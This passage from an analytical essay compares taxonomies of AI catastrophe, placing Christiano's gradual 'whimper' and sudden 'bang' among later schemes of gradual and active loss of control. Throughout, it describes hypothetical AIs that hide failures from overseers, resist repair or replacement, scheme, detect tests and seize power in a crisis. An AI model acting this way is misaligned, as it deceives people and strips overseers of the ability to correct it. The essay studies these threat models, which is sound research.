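
One of the team's members replied that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which isn't useful. An extra detail is worth adding if the story still covers most of the probability and the detail suggests a remedy. He guessed the odds were about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misaligned AI would involve explicit deception. If the AI knows it is doing something its designers didn't intend, researchers can try to extract that knowledge.

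These odds don't compare the same things as the 2020 survey, where the whimper and the bang were nearly equal. An AI in the whimper could also deceive people explicitly. In Christiano's story, police systems hide their failures from citizens, and he says the AIs understand what they are doing, so a catastrophe like that would count towards the 20.

The critic distinguished two kinds of deception. An AI might conclude that people would shut it down if they knew its goal, and so decide to hide the goal. Or training might leave it with habits that happen to deceive, much as people with flattering views of themselves mislead others. The team member thought researchers could reasonably hope to detect both. The critic agreed this was possible in principle, but said someone looking only for thoughts about deceiving humans would miss the second kind.

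Another commenter asked how habits like these could threaten humanity, since a language model that wanted to deceive everyone it talked to would fool a lot of people but wouldn't be working towards anything. The critic answered that companies will let AIs run large parts of the world because it pays. AIs whose deceptions happen to bring them power will tend to make more money, so the market will favour them, just as it favours profitable companies, without any AI having to plan it.

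That reply suggests a whimper in which power-seeking comes from economic selection. This resembles the start of the bang, where influence-seeking is also selected for, but by training rather than the market. DeepMind's definition of misaligned power-seeking requires an AI that seeks power as a step towards its goals, so this case would probably stay under the interaction of multiple systems. But the AIs might count as influence-seeking under the causal model, which doesn't require them to aim explicitly for control.

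### What decides the placement

| Scheme | Whimper | Bang |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda's threat models | A class of its own | No class of its own, but fits under power-seeking |
| The commenter's revision | A kind of power-seeking | Not discussed, but fits under power-seeking |
| Causal model | Loss of control through bad proxies | Loss of control through influence-seeking |
| DeepMind | Specification gaming and the interaction of multiple systems | Both causes and misaligned power-seeking |

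Only the commenter's revision removes the distinction between the whimper and power-seeking. The causal model groups the two stories together but gives each its own condition, while DeepMind separates them by path and partly by cause. Most of the disagreement is about whether the whimper can become permanent if the AIs don't seek power.

Suppose a city discovers that its police AI has been suppressing complaints, and votes to replace it. If the AI doesn't interfere, the city may buy another system trained on equally bad measures, but it can keep trying. It would be stuck for good only if nobody ever learned to train a better one. If the AI hides the evidence before the vote, or discredits the people who found it, the city may never get another chance. An AI that does this to keep its complaint figures low is seeking power in DeepMind's sense, even though it doesn't want power for its own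 sake.

Christiano's text is closer to the second case, because his systems conceal their failures and resist large repairs. This is a reason to treat the whimper's ending as a form of power-seeking, though its cause still differs from the bang's. A version in which the systems didn't resist at all would belong in Nanda's separate class, but someone would still have to explain why people never recover.

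## Classifications by gradual or sudden loss of control, 2023–2026

The taxonomies of 2021 and 2022 sorted existing stories, usually including Christiano's two. Several schemes published since 2023 instead classify by whether people lose control gradually or suddenly. Their definitions don't mention the whimper or the bang, so readers have to infer from the wording where the two stories belong.

### Who is accountable for the harm

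Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classified large-scale harms from AI by accountability. Their scheme is a decision tree, modelled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to make sure they cover every possible failure. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is mainly accountable for the AI. The later questions are about what that group expected and intended.

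| Type | Who made the AI, and what they expected |
|---|---|
| 1. Diffusion of responsibility | No unified group is mainly accountable |
| 2. Bigger than expected | A group that expected no major effect on society |
| 3. Worse than expected | A group that expected a major effect but no substantial risk |
| 4. Wilful indifference | A group that anticipated harm but didn't intend it |
| 5. Criminal weaponisation | A non-state group that intended harm |
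| 6. State weaponisation | A state that intended harm |

In Critch and Russell's taxonomy, the speed of the harm doesn't affect its type. Type 1 includes both the "flash crash" of 2010 and the Production Web, Critch's story about automated firms. In the flash crash, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. The Production Web takes years. In Critch and Russell's version, the firms pass an inflection point after which they do more harm than good, but the change is so gradual that the characters can hardly perceive it.

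The whimper resembles the Production Web up to that point, but the Production Web's automated firms end up with no commercial reason to protect people. The whimper's AIs still optimise measures such as the public's reported sense of security, so they need people to seem content.

Critch and Russell don't cite the 2019 post. The whimper as a whole would be Type 1 under their first question, because no single group builds its millions of optimisers, but a small part of it could be a different type. In their Corrupt Mediator story, governments negotiate with the help of one company's software, which learns to maximise how much they use it. It settles minor disputes to officials' satisfaction but makes treaties more and more complicated. Eventually governments depend on it, trade declines and wars become more frequent. The story is a small-scale version of Christiano's "get what you measure"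 problem, but it is Type 3 because one company made the software and meant well.

The bang's type also depends on how many developers supplied the AIs. If many developers accidentally train influence-seeking AIs, the bang is Type 1. If every organisation licenses the same model, as Hubinger expected, one company is accountable, and the bang is Type 3, or Type 4 if the company foresaw the danger. But the scheme gives no reason to classify the bang separately from the whimper.

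### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, divided risks mainly by how suddenly they occur. She defined a decisive risk as the possibility that superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends in extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller disruptions that weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

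Her example of the second kind takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made reasonable public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are used for cyberattacks, democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society survives each of these problems until an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

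Kasirzadeh lists three differences between the two pathways. She doesn't cite the 2019 post, so the last two columns of this table are an inference.

| | Decisive | Accumulative | Whimper | Bang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AIs that cause local disruptions | Many AIs | Many AIs |
| Spread | Rapid, through the whole of society | Along particular routes between sectors | Separately, in many institutions | A cascade that starts locally and then spreads widely |
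| Development | Accelerates with nothing to check it | Disruptions interact and build up | Builds up, with no trigger | Builds up until a crisis triggers it |

The bang fits the accumulative definition better than the whimper does, although the obvious guess is that the whimper is accumulative and the bang decisive. The bang involves many AIs, a long period in which society becomes more fragile, and a shock that sets off a cascade. The whimper has no triggering event, and its society doesn't collapse.

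The bang still doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's definition very well. In her example, AI makes society fragile by repeatedly damaging it, whereas in the bang society grows fragile because AI works well and people come to depend on it. Martin's Compounding Disasters, in which repeated AI failures weaken society until the AIs can take over, is closer to her definition than either of Christiano's stories.

The stories also differ in why nobody recovers. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity permanently losing its potential. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread around the world, but people recovered from it, so it's weak evidence that a worse one would be permanent. In the bang story, unlike in her example, humanity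 can't recover because survivors can't get rid of the powerful AIs left behind.

Chin later defined "gradual loss of control" in terms very close to Kasirzadeh's, with small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event. But in Chin's flowchart for this category, AIs take over people's jobs, and people lose their autonomy and income and eventually can't afford to survive. That process doesn't need a critical event. A category broad enough to cover both the definition and the flowchart would include the whimper story and most of the bang story.

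### The moment when people lose control

Whether a taxonomy classifies the bang as gradual or sudden depends on which change it treats as the loss of control. People can lose the ability to recover long before the AIs stop obeying, and they may not find out until even later.

| Story | People lose the ability to recover | AIs stop obeying | People find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whimper | Gradually | No single moment, though they eventually oppose large repairs | Perhaps never with any agreement |
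| Bang | Gradually, before the crisis | Suddenly, during the crisis | Almost at once |
| Bloodless bang | Gradually | Perhaps years before anyone tests them | When they ignore an order, or never |

Suppose an automated army would refuse an order to disarm from year 7 onwards, but no leader gives that order until year 12. Until then, the army follows every routine instruction, and its leaders believe they are in charge. A classification based on dramatic events would date the loss of control to year 12, while one based on who could overrule whom would date it to year 7, even though nothing visible happens that year. If the AIs keep power through legal means or manipulation, as Christiano also allows, there may never be a dramatic event.

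A bang without bloodshed therefore looks gradual from outside, and if it is spread out enough, it has no obvious date. A LessWrong review of *What failure looks like* described the bang as a treacherous turn, in which an AI that has behaved well turns on people, except that it happens piecemeal in many systems across society.

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, from January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wrote that he used to expect something like Christiano's *What failure looks like*, but with scheming becoming prominent much earlier. Scheming means that an AI secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. He was now converging on a different story, which he called "catastrophe through chaos". He did not claim the story was new, and he stressed that it was his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for AI development as a whole.

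Hobbhahn treated the 2019 post as a single story and didn't assign his new story to either half. But his amendment to the old story affects the timing, because if AIs start scheming early, influence-seekers would already be at work while people were still fixing bad measures. The slow preparation for the bang would then overlap with most of the whimper.

### Gradual disempowerment and the whimper

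In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improved only in small steps and AIs never coordinated to seek power. They say economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought, which gives institutions a reason to meet human needs. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this second reason because it has always applied.

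AI could remove that reason by doing almost everything people do, more cheaply. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose business to firms that don't. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI takes only computing power, and employers of people must also pay minimum wages and payroll taxes. People would stop learning skills that they expected AIs to take over, which would make them even less competitive. As wages disappeared, people would lose much of their power as consumers. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.

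The changes would then reinforce one another. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profited from automation could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become wealthier still.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people may stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs. If an economy produces $Y$, people receive a share $s$ of it, and the things they need cost $p$, then what they can buy is

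$$\frac{sY}{p}.$$

Suppose people now receive all of an output of 100, with $p$ at 1. Output then grows tenfold to 1,000, while their share falls to 15%. Their income rises to 150, making them 50% richer, although 85% of the economy no longer depends on what they want. If AIs' demand for land and energy also makes necessities four times as expensive, people can buy only what 37.5 would have bought before, so they are much poorer than when they started.

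The relative kind is very similar to the whimper. In both, people get richer for a time, those who resist fall behind, and the problem doesn't show up in the usual measures. Christiano lists "appear to be prosperous" among the goals his AIs optimise, and in *Gradual Disempowerment* rapid growth masks the shift in power. In both accounts, human wishes can end up having little influence on the future. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2019 work by Christiano, presumably this post, to support the claim that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, but the citation doesn't classify either of his stories.

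The two accounts differ most in what has to go wrong with the AIs.

| | Whimper | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Original fault | Developers can train AIs only towards measurable goals | Institutions no longer need people |
| Individual AIs must be misaligned | Yes | No |
| Individual AIs must plan | Yes, enough to anticipate and oppose repairs | Yes, enough to replace people who plan |
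| AIs must seek power | Probably, if the result is to be permanent | No |
| Why people don't reverse it | AIs mislead them and resist | They have lost their bargaining power, and each institution makes the others harder to reform |

Suppose a city hands its policing to an AI that is perfectly honest and does whatever the council asks. The city now gets nearly all its revenue from automated data centres, so the council tells the AI to guard them first. Burglaries in residential areas rise. The AI accurately reports every complaint to the council, but the council has little reason to act, because the residents pay almost no tax and nobody would miss their work if they moved away. This is gradual disempowerment without a misaligned AI. In the whimper, the council would want to help the residents, but the AI would hide the complaints.

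Kulveit and colleagues also use "alignment" more broadly, to mean how well any system, whether an AI or an economy, satisfies what people want. In that sense their account is about misalignment too, but of institutions. Successful intent alignment would prevent Christiano's whimper, but Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions isn't enough.

The accounts overlap in one of their six main claims, that where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AIs may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. For example, a company that rewards its staff for keeping users online could get more of the same behaviour from an obedient AI. This is "you get what you measure", but the fault is in the company's aims rather than the AI's training. Both problems could easily occur in the same future.

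Gradual disempowerment doesn't quite match the whimper as early readers understood it when they thought it was about tools rather than agents. A narrow traffic controller, like the one Hobson imagined in 2019, can't replace the people who govern a city. AIs that choose investments, hire staff and run supply chains have to plan, and some would need considerable agency, though they don't need a goal of taking power.

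The account also responds to the commenter on Nanda's overview who asked how a bad state of affairs could last for centuries if AIs didn't seek power. People who pay little tax and can't strike have few ways to force a change, and in the absolute version they may die out before they find one. This response is incomplete, because if AIs still obey their owners, the owners could order them to restore everyone else's influence. The situation is then permanent only if owners never want to do this or never manage to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AIs might effectively own themselves, which would answer this objection, but much would then depend on those AIs' goals.

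Kulveit and colleagues contrast their account with a "coordinated betrayal" and with abrupt action by misaligned AIs, possibly after a period of deception. The bang belongs with these contrasting scenarios because it involves deception and abrupt action, though Christiano's AIs needn't coordinate.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, which it groups in a new class of gradual scenarios. It says both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The earlier whimper story appears to make the same assumption. If mass unemployment or political unrest stalled AI development, people might have time to regain some control. This criticism applies less to the bang once influence-seekers are widespread, because a severe interruption could be the crisis that sets them off.

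### Active and passive loss of control

Governments have mostly encountered these ideas through the *International AI Safety Report*, which the 30 countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) defined loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) widened the definition to include any general-purpose AI that comes to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain control.

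The 2025 edition also divided such scenarios into passive and active losses of control. In a passive loss, people delegate important decisions to AIs that they have no incentive to oversee, or whose reasoning is too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In an active loss, AIs behave in ways that undermine human control. Researchers had paid most attention to active losses that nobody intended.

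The bang is clearly an active loss of control. The whimper starts as a passive one, since competition and good results persuade people to delegate more and more. But its police AIs then hide their failures and its optimisers oppose large repairs, which is active by any ordinary reading. The passive label can mislead. A House of Lords Library summary describes passive loss as something that could happen if people stopped exercising appropriate oversight, but in the whimper people keep inspecting and improving the measures while the AIs get better at satisfying the inspections.

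The active/passive division differs from the gradual/sudden one, and combining the two puts each of these stories in its own category.

| | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive** | Gradual disempowerment | A flash crash that people can't reverse |
| **Active** | The later whimper; the bloodless bang | The bang |

The table combines two schemes, and neither source assigns the stories this way. It shows why the whimper and gradual disempowerment can require different remedies even if human influence declines the same way over time in both. Better detection of deception would help against the whimper but not against gradual disempowerment in which the AIs are honest.

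*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* still used the active and passive labels in October 2026. It focused on active losses of control that nobody intended, which it called "loss of control from power-seeking AI". The bang fits that description, and so does the whimper if its AIs obstruct repairs to protect their scores, as Christiano's later comments suggest.

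According to *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal review that miclchen wrote with an AI model, the 2026 edition of the international report judged that current AIs lacked the capabilities needed for these scenarios but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. Distinguishing tests from real use would help an influence-seeker behave well until it mattered, as in the bang. Finding loopholes is a small version of the whimper's problem, because a model gets a good score without achieving the result that the score was meant to measure.

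*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* also describes a 2025 scale that grades losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a loss affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard the consequences are to interrupt. The scale has three degrees, so one combination of severity and persistence has no name.

| | Easy to interrupt | Hard to interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| **Low severity** | Deviation | No named degree |
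| **High severity** | Bounded loss of control | Strict loss of control |

The bang would be a strict loss of control, and a cascade that society survived would be a bounded loss of control. Much of the whimper falls in the empty cell, because people are comfortable and the harm seems mild, but they are already losing the ability to reverse it. By the time the harm is obviously severe, it is also obviously persistent. A regulator who used this scale to decide when to act could treat the early whimper as a deviation and wait.

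In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology uses another scale, in which corrective measures no longer work at level 5. The institute considers loss of control more likely to emerge gradually than instantly. This view doesn't favour the whimper over the bang, because the influence-seekers in the bang story also gain their position gradually. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, treat loss of control as a range, from an AI that quickly copies itself out of its developers' reach to gradual disempowerment.

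Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term "loss of control" appears in a California bill and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but that policymakers have no shared, usable definition of it. The wording now matters in law because a definition that required an AI to escape or disobey would cover the bang but miss most of the whimper.

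### Whether the whimper is an existential risk

All these classifications assume that a gradual loss of control could be an existential catastrophe. On 2 February 2024, a critic on LessWrong disputed this in *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk*, and put the combined chance that Christiano's two stories would lead to existential catastrophe below 0.1%. The critic pointed out that Christiano hadn't clearly said they would, but that other researchers, including Ngo, had interpreted him that way.

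The critic used a strict definition that counts only extinction, or a dystopia or collapse lasting billions of years. Isolated peoples in the Amazon barely depend on the rest of the world, so broken technology elsewhere wouldn't kill them. Europe recovered from the fall of Rome in about a thousand years. The critic therefore thought that things breaking would be very unlikely to end humanity, and that both of Christiano's stories were about things breaking, with no deliberate takeover.

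Four further assumptions supported the low estimate. Each AI would be far from able to take over alone. Each would run only a small part of the world, probably less than 1%. The AIs would have different goals and often work against one another. People would deploy them years apart, which would leave time to learn from each failure. If an automated company used too much oxygen, for example, lawsuits and regulation would follow.

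Commenters objected most strongly to the idea that nobody takes over. One said that Part II, the bang, can fairly be called an intentional takeover, and that Part I, the whimper, is more intentional than the critic implied because its AIs understand what is happening. Christiano's text supports the claim about the bang, since its AIs deliberately position themselves to have influence after the crisis. Much of the bang seems to fit what the critic had classed as a separate and more serious risk, "coordinated multipolar takeover", and compared with Rome's reliance on frontier tribes that eventually turned on Rome.

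Another commenter thought the four assumptions had almost no bearing on the main way the whimper could cause extinction. Public outcry about oxygen would work only while people still controlled the media and the government. Later, AIs with different goals would settle such questions among themselves, and human opinion would count only if some of them cared about it. Someone else put the chance of extinction at about 90%, and compared human extinction to how people have nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to.

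These replies depend on AIs becoming powerful enough to ignore people. In a later update, the critic accepted that most readers had more powerful AIs in mind, in positions such as head of state, and that such AIs could cause human extinction if they all worked together. But the critic still expected a balance of power. If an AI chief executive endangered the air supply, an AI journalist would expose it and an AI policymaker would restrict it.

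That reply assumes that developers can train AI journalists and regulators to serve the public interest, which the whimper story denies. If they could, they could presumably train the AI chief executive to do so too. Otherwise, the AI journalist would expose the company only if exposure happened to improve whatever its developers measured, such as the number of readers. Rivalry between AIs could still protect people by accident, since an AI might expose a competitor for its own benefit. A commenter doubted that rivalry would prevail, because people mostly want to coordinate when there are gains from trade, and developers will train AIs to be cooperative.

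The critic's argument about timing is stronger. Gradual deployment allows people to correct mistakes and ban particular uses, as Dutch secondary schools have done with smartphones in lessons. A commenter answered that society hadn't responded effectively to polarisation on social media. The critic inferred that people consider social media worth having on balance, and expected a much firmer response to a threat of extinction. In the whimper, though, people disagree about whether there is a threat. The critic was counting on public awareness, which a survey had put at around 19%, to rise as AI improved.

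The proposed remedy also depends on which AIs people deploy. The critic argued that technical alignment wouldn't reduce the danger and might increase it, because people would give powerful positions only to AIs that reliably did what their users wanted. Better alignment would therefore lead people to hand over more power. This argument fits gradual disempowerment fairly well, but it fits the whimper less well because AIs in that story get powerful positions by seeming reliable on every available measure.

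After the discussion, the critic still thought an existential catastrophe unlikely but was no longer confident enough to put an upper limit on its probability. Part of the disagreement was about definitions. One commenter proposed that a permanently bad society should count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, and the critic answered that this could include anything less than ideal. The critic relied on a list of outcomes from the philosopher Toby Ord, which has no obvious place for a comfortable society that has lost its say over the future. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Ord, but to argue that such a society would be an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's.
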